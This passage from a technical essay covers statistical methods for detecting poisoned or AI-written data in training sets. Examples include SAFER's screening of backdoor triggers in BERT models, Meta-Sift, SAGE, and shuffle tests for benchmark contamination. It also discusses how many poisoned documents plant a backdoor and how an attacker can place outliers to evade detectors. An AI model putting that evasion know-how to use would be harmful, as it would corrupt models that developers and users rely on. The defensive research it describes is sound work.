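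where the xᵢ are the scores, and f and g are the densities of clean and contaminated scores. In Case B, this reduces the standard error to about 0.25 percentage points.

The accuracy of both estimates depends on how well the tester knows what contamination looks like. As in the earlier example with a million scores, a few very unusual examples can produce the same excess as a larger number of less unusual ones.

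### Measuring AI-written text

The best-known use of this method is measuring how much of a text collection is AI-written. The same mixture formula applies to poisoned training sets. Unlike a defender against poisoning, though, researchers in these studies can generate samples of the contamination with a chatbot.

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated the share of AI-written sentences in the peer reviews of four AI conferences. Some adjectives had suddenly become common in such reviews. In reviews for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), "meticulous" was about 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence as before. The method has four steps.

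1. Take about 40,000 ICLR reviews from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and record the share of sentences that contain each adjective.
2. Give a language model papers and the instructions for reviewers, and record the same shares in the reviews it writes.
3. Compute the probability of each new sentence under both sets of shares. This is a product over all adjectives in the vocabulary, with the adjective's share as the factor if it occurs in the sentence and one minus the share if it doesn't.
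4. Find the ε that maximises the likelihood of all the new sentences together.

To check the method, Liang and colleagues mixed older human reviews with AI-written ones in known proportions. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the truth for ICLR and within 2.4 points for two other conferences. The best detector that classifies texts one at a time was off by up to 6.2 and 11.2 points, respectively.

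On real reviews, the estimate for ICLR rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT to 10.6% after it. The estimates for the other three conferences were between 6.5% and 16.9%, while reviews for the Nature journals showed no significant increase. In further tests, having a chatbot correct a review's grammar hardly changed the estimate, but reviews that a chatbot expanded from an outline counted almost fully as AI writing.

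Liang, Zhang and colleagues later applied the method to 1.1 million papers in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025). They estimated that, by September 2024, AI had substantially modified 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts and 7.7% of those in mathematics abstracts. The dissertation *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports shares of up to 24% in areas such as press releases, job postings and United Nations texts. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that a commercial tool that classifies whole reviews labelled over 21% of the 75,000 reviews for ICLR 2026 as AI-generated.

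The method is too coarse for most poisoning. In the 2025 study, the estimates for November 2022 were between 2.4% and 3.4% in four fields, although ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month. The 95% confidence interval for computer science was 2.1% to 2.7%, which excludes the true value of roughly zero because the interval accounts for chance variation but not for errors in the model of clean text. More data would narrow the interval without correcting the error. An error of this size would hide poisoning in 1% of a source's documents.

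### Why an unknown poison allows only a lower bound

Even for AI-written text, the estimate depends on the tester's samples of contamination. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point out that two earlier studies estimated the AI share of the same kind of computer science abstracts from early 2024 at 35% and 18%. The studies used different models and prompts to generate their AI text.

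Their alternative needs no AI samples. The unknown p₁ can't be more than 1, so replacing it with 1 in the formula gives the smallest possible ε:

ε ≥ (q − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

For example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues extended the trend from 2018 to 2022 and estimated that the word would have appeared in 33% without AI. The bound is 0.17/0.67, so AI contributed to at least 25% of the abstracts.

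The bound is close to the true share only if nearly every contaminated text shows the sign. Holzwarth and colleagues counted texts that contained at least one word from a long list of words that AI favours, and estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers in December 2025 were AI-assisted. They treat these figures as estimates, not just lower bounds, because almost every AI-assisted text should contain at least one word from such a list. In simulations, the method's estimates were always within two percentage points of the true share. The figures are much higher than those of Liang and colleagues, partly because Holzwarth and colleagues count a paper if AI was used on any part of it. The figures also depend on the assumption that human vocabulary would have continued its earlier trend.

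The same bound works for any score. The table applies it to Case B, where the true share is 1%. The last column subtracts 1.64 standard errors, giving a figure the tester can claim with 95% confidence if they chose the limit in advance.

| Limit | Expected bound | Standard error (points) | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16% | 0.05 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 0.17 | 0.21% |
| 1 | 0.81% | 0.44 | 0.09% |
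| −1 | 0.99% | 2.3 | none |

Lowering the limit puts more of the contaminated examples above it, so the expected bound approaches the true share. But it also puts more clean examples above it, and chance variation in their number soon obscures the excess. At best, the tester can typically claim about 21 of the 100 contaminated examples.

No corresponding upper bound exists. A segment could always contain further examples that don't belong there but score exactly like clean ones.

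### Counting outliers without naming them

A bound on the whole segment doesn't show where the contamination is. In *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*, Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2026) provide a lower bound on the contamination in any group of examples within the segment, even one the tester picks after seeing the scores.

1. Give each example a conformal p-value, here (1 + k)/(m + 1), where k of the m reference examples score at least as high.
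2. For every possible subset of the segment, test whether all its members could be clean.
3. Rule out a subset only if the test rejects it and every larger subset that contains it.
4. For any group of interest, find the largest part of it that step 3 hasn't ruled out. The number of examples left over is the lower bound.

Suppose a segment has only four documents, A, B, C and D, with p-values of 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.60. None is below 0.10, so at the 10% level no document is suspicious alone. The subset test here is Fisher's method, which rejects if the product of the p-values is too small. (The limits below are for independent p-values. Conformal p-values share a reference, so the real limits are somewhat stricter.)

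| Subset | Product of p-values | Limit at the 10% level | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.0010 | 0.0013 | Yes |
| A, B, C | 0.0017 | 0.0049 | Yes |
| A, B, D | 0.0079 | 0.0049 | No |
| A, C, D | 0.0086 | 0.0049 | No |
| B, C, D | 0.0094 | 0.0049 | No |

The largest subset that could be clean has three documents, so at least one of the four is contaminated. The test also rules out A, B and C all being clean, so the tester can say with 90% confidence that at least one of them is contaminated. But every pair of documents belongs to some subset of three that passed, so the tester can't tell which.

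The guarantee holds for all groups at once because only one test has to be right. All the clean examples together form one of the subsets, and the test wrongly rejects that subset at most 10% of the time. When the test doesn't reject it, step 3 can't rule out any group of clean examples, so no bound can exceed the real number of contaminated ones.

A segment of 10,000 examples has far too many subsets to test one by one, but for suitable tests, shortcuts give the same answer quickly. Magnani and colleagues tried the method on simulated particle collisions, with a few unusual events hidden among ordinary ones. Each test set had 10,000 events, and the reference set for the p-values had 1,000. The software automatically selected the scoring model and the subset test, using separate data.

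| Unusual events | Share | Chance of detecting any | Median lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 0 |
| 200 | 2% | 16% | 0 |
| 500 | 5% | 69% | 68 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 98% | 624 |
| 1,500 | 15% | 100% | 1,094 |

The bound is informative at 10% and nearly useless at 2%, where the detection rate is barely above the test's allowed false alarm rate of 10%. The experiment also shows that choosing a test carelessly can produce far more false alarms. When Magnani and colleagues tried every combination of model and test on the same data and kept the most striking result, they "detected" unusual events in 47% of the sets that had none.

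Another experiment simulated an attacker who tries to stay hidden. For each outlier, the attacker drew three ordinary data points and kept the one closest to a detector's decision boundary. Each outlier was an ordinary point, but the outliers' scores were too similar to one another. Five standard subset tests were ineffective, but a sixth, which estimated the shape of the outlier score distribution from the data, found the outliers.

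### Splitting the segment

A tester can also narrow down the contamination by splitting a flagged segment and testing the parts, but random splits make the contamination harder to detect. In Case A, the contamination shifts the average by 5 standard errors. Each random half has about 250 contaminated examples among 5,000, which shift its average by only 3.5 standard errors. After four rounds there are 16 parts of 625 examples, each with an expected shift of 1.25 standard errors. A Bonferroni correction for 16 tests requires a shift of 2.7, so on average the test would flag only about one of the 16 parts, although all are about equally contaminated.

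Splitting works if it separates the contamination from the clean data. If all 500 contaminated examples came from accounts in one half, that half's average would move by 7.1 standard errors. The average of a part with a share s of the examples and a share c of the contamination moves by c/√s times as many standard errors as the whole segment's average. A half is easier to flag than the whole only if it has more than 71% of the contamination, and a tenth only if it has more than 32%.

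It is best to divide the segment by features an attacker would have found hard to avoid, such as the account that posted a text or the date it appeared. Dividing it by score and then running an ordinary test on the parts is misleading, because the higher-scoring half of a clean segment will always look contaminated. The closed-testing bound remains valid for parts chosen by score because it covers every subset in advance. A tester can use it to bound the number of contaminated examples among the 500 highest-scoring, and then among the top 100.

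### Ranking the examples

To decide which examples to look at first, the tester can estimate how likely each one is to be contaminated. Let h(x) be the density of scores in the segment at score x, and f(x) the density in clean data. Then

probability of contamination at score x = 1 − (1 − ε) f(x)/h(x)

In Case B, the probability that an example is contaminated is about 7% at a score of 2, 36% at 3 and 80% at 4. The ranking of examples by this probability depends only on the ratio of h to f, so the tester can rank them by comparing the segment with the reference, without knowing ε or what the contamination looks like.

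The ratio can also find contamination that isn't extreme. In the earlier example, the template's 500 copies all score exactly 0, which is the clean average, so no upper limit on scores would catch them. But the band from −0.01 to 0.01 would contain about 576 examples instead of the expected 80, and about 87% of those 576 would come from the template. The ratio is less reliable in the far tail, because a reference set of 1,000 examples has only one or two scores above 3.

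*SAFER* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this probability to screen inputs to a trained model that may have a backdoor. It therefore defends the model at inference time and does not clean the training data. It needs a clean reference and a batch of inputs, some of which may contain the trigger.

SAFER first estimates the share of clean inputs from the tenth of the score range where clean inputs look most normal. That range should hold 10% of the clean inputs and, by assumption, none of the poisoned ones. If it holds 8% of the batch, about 80% of the batch is clean. This estimate is one minus the earlier lower bound on ε. SAFER then computes each input's probability of being poisoned and accepts inputs in order, starting with the safest, as long as the average probability among those accepted stays below a target.

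Hu and colleagues tested SAFER on three text-classification tasks with four kinds of trigger, in batches that were 20% poisoned. They aimed for at most 10% of accepted inputs to be poisoned. The poisoned share exceeded this target in 13 of 48 combinations of task, trigger, score and model (BERT or RoBERTa), but never by more than 1.7 percentage points. With the better of two scores, SAFER also accepted at least 92% of the clean inputs. An older filter called STRIP did hardly better than accepting everything, with 18% to 20% of its accepted inputs poisoned. In one test with 60% poison, the poisoned share of SAFER's accepted inputs reached 14%. SAFER's formal guarantee applies only as the reference and the batch become very large.

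The method would be hard to apply to lightly contaminated training data. If 1% of a segment is contaminated, a 10% target accepts the whole segment. To halve the contamination in Case B, the tester would need a 0.5% target, and even a perfect ranking would then discard about 250 clean examples along with 50 contaminated ones. SAFER's estimate of the clean share is also too noisy. With 10,000 examples, its standard error is about 3 percentage points, three times the contaminated share the tester wants to measure.

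### Drop, inspect or remove

The developer can respond to a flag by dropping the segment, having people read part of it, or deleting the highest-ranked examples. The table compares these responses for the two invented cases, assuming that readers recognise every contaminated example they see and delete only those.

| Response | Case A: contaminated removed (of 500) | Case A: clean lost | Case B: contaminated removed (of 100) | Case B: clean lost |
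|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the segment | 500 | 9,500 | 100 | 9,900 |
| Delete the 200 highest-ranked | 60 | 140 | 44 | 156 |
| Read the 200 highest-ranked | 60 | 0 | 44 | 0 |
| Read 200 at random | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Dropping the segment is the only response that removes all the contaminated examples. If the source is too valuable to drop, the best first step is usually to read the highest-ranked examples. In Case B, about one in five of these would be contaminated, which may be enough to show what the poison looks like. The developer can then search for the rest, for instance by looking for a shared phrase.

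A random sample is much less efficient for finding contamination, but it gives an estimate of ε that doesn't depend on the score or the reference. The sample has to be large, though. In Case B, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing no contaminated examples.

Deleting the highest-ranked examples may be enough if the poison needs a minimum number of documents to work. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents planted the backdoor and 100 did not. Suppose a source of 25,000 documents contains 250 poisoned ones, which score 2 standard deviations above clean ones on average. Deleting every document that scores more than about 1.75 standard deviations above the clean average would leave 100 poisoned documents. It would also delete about 1,000 clean documents, or 4% of the source. The figure of 100 comes from a single kind of attack, so a developer can't assume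 that it is safe for others.

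## How large and how clean must the reference be, and can the data supply their own?

Most of the earlier figures for Cases A and B assume that the tester knows the exact score distribution of clean examples. In practice, the tester has only a reference sample. Its scores vary by chance, like the segment's, and it may contain some contaminated examples.

### How large?

When the tester compares n segment scores with m reference scores, both samples add chance variation. The comparison is only as precise as one between a known background and a segment of

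nm / (n + m)

scores. This number is the effective sample size. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test multiplies the largest gap between the two cumulative curves by its square root.

In Case A, the expected gap of 0.0191 gives a result of 1.9 when the background is known, well above the 5% limit of 1.36. Using a reference of 10,000 scores instead reduces the effective sample size to 5,000, whose square root is 70.7, so the result falls to 1.35, just under the limit. Individual results vary around that value, so the test would catch Case A a little more than half the time instead of nine times in ten.

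| Reference size | Effective sample size | Case A: Kolmogorov-Smirnov (limit 1.36) | Case A: average, in standard errors (limit 1.64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 909 | 0.58 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 1.35 | 3.5 |
| 40,000 | 8,000 | 1.71 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 | 9,091 | 1.83 | 4.8 |
| Known background | 10,000 | 1.91 | 5.0 |

A reference ten times as large as the segment lowers the result by only about 5%, so collecting a larger reference would help these two tests very little. But a larger segment can't make up for a small reference. Comparing a million segment scores with 1,000 reference scores gives an effective sample size of 999.

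Tests that look at the tail need a larger reference, because few clean examples score that high. In Case B, the excess of scores above 3 falls from 4.3 standard deviations to about 3.0 if the expected number is estimated from a reference of 10,000. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule for limits taken from a reference of m examples. If the tester aims for a false-positive rate α, the actual rate typically misses it by a fraction of about 1/√(mα), where mα is the number of reference examples beyond the limit. To get within about 10% of the intended rate, the tester therefore needs about 100 reference examples beyond the limit, which requires 10,000 in total for a 1% limit and 100,000 for a 0.1% limit.

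### One reference, many p-values

Several of the methods above compute every example's conformal p-value from the same reference. If the reference happens to have too few high scores, every high-scoring example in the segment gets a p-value that is too small. These errors are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel when the tester combines the p-values.

Bates and colleagues prove that the p-values of any two clean examples have a correlation of 1/(m + 2). With 1,000 reference examples, that is only about 0.001. But a segment of 3,000 examples contains about 4.5 million pairs, and together they multiply the variance of a combined result by 1 + n/m, which is 4 here. (This is the effective sample size again, since dividing n by 1 + n/m gives nm/(n + m).)

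Fisher's method then falsely flags 20.5% of clean segments instead of 5%. As the segment grows relative to the reference, this false-alarm rate approaches 50%. These rates are averages over many possible references, and a tester with only one may face a much higher rate. When the segment is three times as large as the reference, one reference in ten produces a false-alarm rate of about 72% or more.

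To correct Fisher's method, the tester divides the statistic's excess over its clean average by √(1 + n/m), adds the clean average back, and compares the result with the usual limit. This restores the 5% false-alarm rate on average over references, but an unlucky reference can still produce far too many false alarms.

To give a guarantee that covers the tester's own reference, Bates and colleagues raise the p-values enough that, for at least 90% of references, they are all valid at once. With 1,000 reference examples, one version of this method raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. Once the reference is fixed, the p-values of different examples are independent, so the tester can use the adjusted ones in any test that requires independence, though the adjustment lowers power.

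Some procedures need no correction. The Mann-Whitney formula already includes the size of the reference, and Magnani and colleagues note that such rank tests remain exact whatever the distribution of clean scores. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg method still controls the average share of false discoveries when the tester applies it to single examples. However, Magnani and colleagues warn that bounds on the number of contaminated examples derived from higher criticism require independent p-values.

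### How clean?

Suppose a fraction ε₀ of the reference has the same kind of contamination as the segment. The two distributions then differ by

(ε − ε₀)(G − F)

so the test can see only the excess of contamination in the segment. If the segment in Case A is 5% contaminated and the reference 3%, the average differs by 2 standard errors instead of 5, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov result is 0.77 instead of 1.9. These figures assume an unlimited reference, so collecting more of the same reference data wouldn't help.

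Precision grows with the square root of the amount of data, so recovering the original result takes (5/2)², or about six times as many examples. The tester would need 1.6 times as many if the reference were 1% contaminated and 25 times as many if it were 4% contaminated. If both sets are 5% contaminated, no amount of data is enough. If the reference is more contaminated than the segment, the segment's scores look too low, and a test that checks only for raised scores will not flag it.

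The estimate of the contaminated fraction is also too low. Even a tester who knew exactly how contaminated examples score would put the segment's contamination at about 2.1% instead of 5%.

A comparison of whole distributions therefore loses power gradually as the reference gets dirtier. Other defences can fail much more abruptly. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found this in *META-SIFT* when they put poisoned examples into the trusted data (the "base set") of five image defences. The last column shows the result with no defence or, for the first two, the result of guessing.

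| Defence | Poisoned examples in base set | Measure | Clean base set | Contaminated base set | No defence, or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector (finds poisoned images) | 1 of 100 | poisoned images found | 99.95% | 3.1% | 50% |
| MNTD (finds backdoored models) | 10 of 1,000 | chance of ranking a backdoored model above a clean one | 99.9% | 62.8% | 50% |
| I-BAU (removes backdoors) | 8 of 1,000 | attack success | 12.6% | 81.8% | 97.4% |
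| Neural Cleanse (removes backdoors) | 30 of 1,000 | attack success | 18.8% | 62.7% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net (copes with wrong labels) | 20 of 100 | model accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% | 70.0% |

According to the study's abstract, poisoning less than 1% of the points can do dramatic harm, but only I-BAU's base set was less than 1% poisoned. MW-Net still did better than no defence when 20% of its base set was mislabelled.

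I-BAU is so sensitive because it retrains the model on a few base-set images. It first pastes a possible trigger onto them, so that the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. A poisoned image in the base set teaches that link again. In a two-sample test, by contrast, one bad example among 100 changes the proportion of the reference with any given property by at most one percentage point.

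### Sifting a clean subset out of the suspect data

A developer who has no trusted data could try to extract some from the suspect data. This is easier than removing all the poison, because the developer needs to find only some of the clean examples. But ordinary outlier scores do it badly. Zeng and colleagues tested five automated methods on CIFAR-10 by having each pick the 1,000 images it rated cleanest. In most settings the chosen set contained poison, often more than a random choice would.

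The worst result came from a method based on the assumption that a network learns poisoned images quickly. The method therefore favours images that the network fits badly at first when it selects a clean set. This assumption did not suit data in which 20% of the labels were random. The worst-fitting images were mostly mislabelled, and so was about 90% of the supposedly clean set.

Zeng and colleagues' Meta-Sift instead uses the idea that a model trained only on clean examples should do badly on poisoned ones. It looks for the split of the data that makes a model trained on one part do worst on the other. There are far too many possible splits to try, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 rather than assigning it to one part.

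1. Train a classifier on all the data for one pass.
2. Add a small network that turns each example's loss, a measure of how badly the classifier fits it, into a weight. In a second pass, train the classifier mainly on examples with high weights, and adjust the small network so that poorly fitted examples get low weights.
3. Repeat the first two steps with different random seeds, which gives several pairs of networks.
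4. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur every image, have each pair weigh the altered versions, and average the weights.
5. Keep the images with the highest weights in each class.

On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift picked 1,000 images without a single poisoned one in all 12 attack settings. It did equally well on three small subsets of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The frequency detector, which needs only 100 trusted images, worked almost as well with Meta-Sift's selection as with images known to be clean. Against one attack, it found 88.5% of poisoned images with Meta-Sift's selection, 89.3% with a clean base set, and 44.9% with a random one.

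Meta-Sift can't extract much more than that without losing purity. On GTSRB, a data set of traffic signs, it could select about 4,000 clean images, or 10% of the data, when the attacker had changed labels. When the attacker had changed only the images, precision stayed high up to about 2,000 selected images. The main experiments also used large amounts of poison, 10% to 33% of the targeted class or 20% of the whole data set.

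Even a perfectly clean sifted subset can be a worse reference for the tests in the earlier sections than a random sample with a little contamination. Meta-Sift picks the examples it is most confident about, so its subset is not a random sample of clean data and is likely to lack unusual clean examples. The tests need those examples to estimate how many high scores are normal. Suppose the sifting removes only the clean examples that score above 2, which are 2.3% of the total. The reference's average falls by 0.055, and every clean segment then looks at least as contaminated as Case A.

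### What should be in a small verified set?

Someone checking examples by hand may find poisoned ones as well as clean ones, and the method in *SAGE* uses both. Its standard verified set for CIFAR-10 has only 22 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. For every other training image, the method computes the average similarity-weighted share of poison among the verified images, and deletes the image if this share is at least one half.

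This method found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in tests against three attacks that change images slightly and leave their labels correct, while deleting no more than 2% of the training data. In the same experiments, Meta-Sift's 1,000 lowest-ranked images contained at most about 105 of the 500, although it was designed to find clean examples rather than to rank poisoned ones.

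The composition of the verified set mattered more than its size. With clean examples from every class, two verified poisoned images were enough to find most of the poison, and the method wrongly deleted about 180 to 220 clean images. When the clean examples were a random sample that ignored class, the method needed about five poisoned images to find as much poison, and it wrongly deleted about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. A random sample this small can easily miss a class, which leaves ordinary images of that class with no clean example to resemble.

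The approach relies on the verified poison resembling the rest of the poison. An attacker could use more varied poison, though this might weaken the attack. The *SAGE* experiments didn't test more varied poison, or what happens if one of the "clean" examples is actually poisoned. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the method found only about half of the poison.

### Where to get a reference

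**Hand-checked samples** are the obvious source, but people don't recognise every kind of poison. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 experts from three data-labelling companies to inspect 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each 10% poisoned. Three experts checked each set. They missed about 8% of images with flipped labels and 11% of images with both a trigger and a wrong label. When only the image had been changed, they missed over 86%, while guessing would miss about 90%. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images. At these rates, inspection would reduce the contamination from 10% to about 1% for flipped labels, but only to about 9.5% for altered images. (These were tiny, blurry pictures, and the results for people reading text could be quite different.)

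Even if readers recognise all contamination, showing that a reference is clean takes a lot of reading. If they check 300 randomly chosen examples and find none contaminated, they can say with 95% confidence only that less than 1% of the reference is contaminated. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 examples, all clean. In Case B, 1% of the segment is contaminated, so 300 clean examples would only just rule out a reference with the same level of contamination. A reference with half that level would pass the same check about one time in five.

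Older snapshots require no new data collection if someone kept them. The studies of AI-written text described earlier used documents from before ChatGPT. For poisoning, the tester has to assume that the snapshot predates the attack, which is much harder to know. The snapshot also has to be comparable with newer data, although topics and writing styles change.

**Trusted suppliers**, such as a publisher that edits everything it prints, take over the work of checking the reference. This assumes that the supplier's controls keep out the contamination in question. That assumption fails if the supplier also collects text from the web, because the same poison could then be in both the reference and the segment. The supplier's edited text may also differ in style from the segment.

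**Records of the training data** could make all of these references more reliable. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes that AI companies keep tamper-proof records of everything that goes into training. The note mainly addresses the risk that insiders, foreign powers or AI systems might secretly make a powerful model loyal to someone. The records would stop an attacker from adding data without leaving a trace, and the company could use the saved data to filter out poison or guide later checks on the finished model.

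These records would suit statistical tests, though Forethought doesn't propose using them that way. If they included where and when each document was collected, a tester could draw a random reference from an older batch and be sure that nobody had altered it since. This matters most with insiders, because someone who can add poison to the training data may be able to add it to the reference too. However, a record can't show that a document was clean when it arrived. Forethought suspects that leading AI companies currently audit only their finished models, so a tester can't assume that such records exist.

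### Fitting the contamination from the suspect data

The remaining methods use no outside reference at all. One is to fit a mixture to the suspect data and look for a group that doesn't belong. Li, Miller and colleagues, in *A BIC-Based Mixture Model Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, do this for labelled data. They use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances how well a model fits against how complicated it is:

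BIC = ½ k ln T − log-likelihood

Here k is the number of model parameters, T is the number of training examples, and a lower value is better. Each additional parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by at least ½ ln T to be worth including.

For spam filtering, the method first models each class of email as a mixture of groups with different word frequencies, and uses the BIC to choose the number of groups. If an attacker has labelled some ordinary emails as spam, those emails probably form their own group within the spam class. Moving them to the groups for ordinary email lowers the BIC, because they fit better there and the model has one fewer group. The method tries such a change for every group, makes the one that lowers the BIC the most, and repeats until no change lowers it. It then deletes every email that fits another class better than its own.

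Li and colleagues added between 1,000 and 6,000 mislabelled emails to a spam collection. The method caught 81% to 90% of them and wrongly deleted 2% to 11% of the correct ones. With 6,000 ordinary emails labelled as spam, a neural network's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 80.3%, and cleaning the data raised it to 94.2%. A bad reference was worse than none in an older version of the method, which treated one class as clean and used it to clean the other. Applied to each class in turn, this version caught only 11% of the 6,000 mislabelled emails and deleted 39% of the correctly labelled ones.

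Instead of using a clean reference, the method assumes that contaminated examples form their own groups and fit a different label better. This assumption suits flipped labels, the only attack in the experiments. It fails if the poison has correct labels, if the data have no labels, as in most pretraining text, or if there is too little poison to form a group. Even the smallest attack on the spam collection made up more than 5% of the training data.

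Without labels, the tester has to rely on the shape of the score distribution. Suppose the tester in Case A knows that clean scores follow a bell curve but not its centre or width. The tester can fit either one bell curve to the segment or two with the same width. The second model has two more parameters, so the BIC applies an extra penalty of ln 10,000, or 9.2, to its log-likelihood. The true mixture improves the expected log-likelihood by only about 1.5, because a single curve that is slightly wider and further to the right fits almost as well. The BIC would therefore usually choose one group and miss the contamination, whereas a tester who knew the clean distribution would find the segment's average 5 standard errors too high. With about 75,000 examples, the improvement would be large enough to outweigh the penalty. But at that size a very slight skew in the clean scores could also produce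 a second group, so the result would depend on knowing the clean shape almost exactly.

### Comparing segments with one another

A tester with many segments can compare each one with a reference pooled from all the others. Suppose there are 1,000 segments of 10,000 examples each, and ten of the segments are contaminated as in Case A. The pooled reference then has nearly ten million examples, of which only about 0.05% are contaminated. The average of a contaminated segment is still about 4.95 standard errors above the reference, only slightly less than with a known background. Tang and colleagues' method for finding poisoned image classes similarly compares each class with the median class.

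Drawing the reference from the data itself assumes that most segments are clean and that clean segments have the same distribution of scores. If the attacker spreads the poison evenly, every segment has the same contaminated fraction as the reference, and the difference is zero. If clean segments naturally differ in topic, style or date, the test will flag harmless ones.

The tester could also compare each week's data from a source with the previous week's. This reduces the differences between sources, but it misses an attacker who adds contamination slowly. If the contaminated fraction rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, it reaches 5% after 50 weeks, but detecting each weekly rise takes 2,500 times as much data as detecting the full 5%. Comparing each new week with the first would avoid the problem if the first week was clean.

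### Shuffling

A shuffling test uses an assumption about order instead of a reference. If the order of a set of examples is arbitrary, the examples are exchangeable, and their original order should not stand out from random orderings.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses question order to test whether a language model has trained on a benchmark, a public set of test questions. A benchmark file usually lists its questions in a fixed order. A model that has seen the file may have partly memorised that order, and will then assign it a higher probability than other orders of the same questions. If the model has never seen the file, memorisation can't raise the probability of the published order, however easy or familiar the questions are.

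The simplest version of the test computes the model's probability for the whole file in its published order and in, say, 100 random orders. If the published order is more probable than all 100, the p-value is 1/101. A smaller p-value requires more shuffles, and the published order must be more probable than nearly all of them. A model can also assign a higher probability to an order it wasn't trained on, for example because similar questions are next to each other.

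Oren and colleagues therefore developed a second version.

1. Cut the file into about 50 pieces of consecutive questions.
2. For each piece, compute the log-probability of the published order.
3. Shuffle the questions within the piece about 50 times and average the log-probabilities.
4. Subtract that average from the result for the published order.
5. Use a t-test, a standard test for averages, to check whether the differences are above zero on average.

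The published order no longer has to beat nearly every shuffle. It is enough that it does slightly better than average in most pieces.

To test the method, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. They added ten benchmarks of about 1,000 questions or fewer, including each between 1 and 100 times, so that together the benchmarks made up about 0.1% of the tokens. The test reliably detected benchmarks that appeared at least ten times, with p-values as low as 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and it sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. In four widely used public models, it found little evidence of widespread contamination.

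The assumption fails if the published order isn't arbitrary, for instance if the questions go from easy to hard. A model might then assign that order a higher probability without having seen the file, causing a false alarm. The test can also miss real contamination. If students post the questions on a homework forum one at a time, the model may learn every answer without seeing the published order.

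The larger limitation for finding poison is that this is a test of a trained model. The tester needs the exact file that might have been in the training data and the probabilities the model assigns to it. The test can confirm a suspicion about a known benchmark but can't search a data set for poison that nobody has seen.

A similar test can use the training data directly if the order in which examples arrived was recorded. The tester scores the segment, looks for a run with an unusually high average, and shuffles the order many times to see how often chance produces one as high. If all 500 contaminated examples in Case A arrived within one run of 1,000, the average of that run would be about 16 standard errors above the clean average. The test needs no clean reference, but it assumes that clean scores don't change over time. It finds nothing if the contamination arrived at a steady rate,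 and it raises a false alarm if the source covered an unusual subject for a while.

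## Why is a reliable background so hard to get for web text?

Even a large, perfectly clean reference can mislead the tester, because clean text from one part of the web scores differently from clean text from another. When contamination is rare, these differences can be much larger than the effect of the contamination.

Suppose 0.1% of the examples in one segment are contaminated and score 2 standard deviations higher than clean ones. The segment's average rises by 0.001 × 2, or 0.002 standard deviations. Another segment is clean but covers a slightly different mix of topics from the reference, which raises its average by 0.05 standard deviations, 25 times as much as the contamination does.

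| Examples in the segment | Contamination, in standard errors | Topic difference, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 1 million | 2 | 50 |
| 100 million | 20 | 500 |

With 10,000 examples, the test usually flags only the clean segment, and with 100 million it flags both. The topic difference is 25 times as large in every row, so more data doesn't help the tester tell the two apart.

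Looking at the tail helps if the topic difference raises every score by the same amount. If that amount is 0.05, a clean segment of a million examples would have about 39 scores above 4 instead of the expected 32. The contamination would have a larger effect, raising the count to about 54. But topics rarely shift every score equally. The average also rises by 0.05 if 2.5% of the documents cover a subject that scores 2 standard deviations higher, such as lists of chemical names. That segment has the same distribution of scores as one with 2.5% contamination, so no test on these scores can distinguish them.

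The only reference sure to match a segment is a random sample of that segment, which contains the same share of contamination. A cleaner reference has to come from another place or time, so it won't match exactly.

### Harmless reasons for a difference

Almost anything that varies between websites can change the scores. A scoring model trained mostly on English predicts Finnish badly, so a few Finnish pages on an English site produce a tail of high perplexities. Tables, code and price lists score differently from ordinary paragraphs, and a cookie notice that appears on thousands of sites has very low perplexity. A judge model that rates how worrying a text is will probably give a clean computer security forum higher ratings than a clean gardening blog.

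A page's date affects its score because new names and events keep appearing. The name of a company founded in 2026 is not in the training data of a model trained in 2024, so recent pages can look unusual just because they are recent. The growing share of AI-written text, which the studies described earlier measured, also changes the background from year to year. Copied pages distort it too, since a widely copied press release adds a bump to the distribution at whatever score it receives.

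The developer's own processing can also create differences. A quality filter applied to the reference but not to the segment has the same effect as the sifting described earlier. Removing the 1% of clean documents with the highest perplexity lowers the reference's average by 0.027 standard deviations, more than 13 times the effect of the contamination above.

A tester can't get a reliable background just by choosing a reputable site, because its pages may include text that the site's editors didn't write. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reported in July 2026 that outsiders can place text on pages they don't own, across many web domains, and that some of this text survives the usual filtering.

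### The same images against a different background

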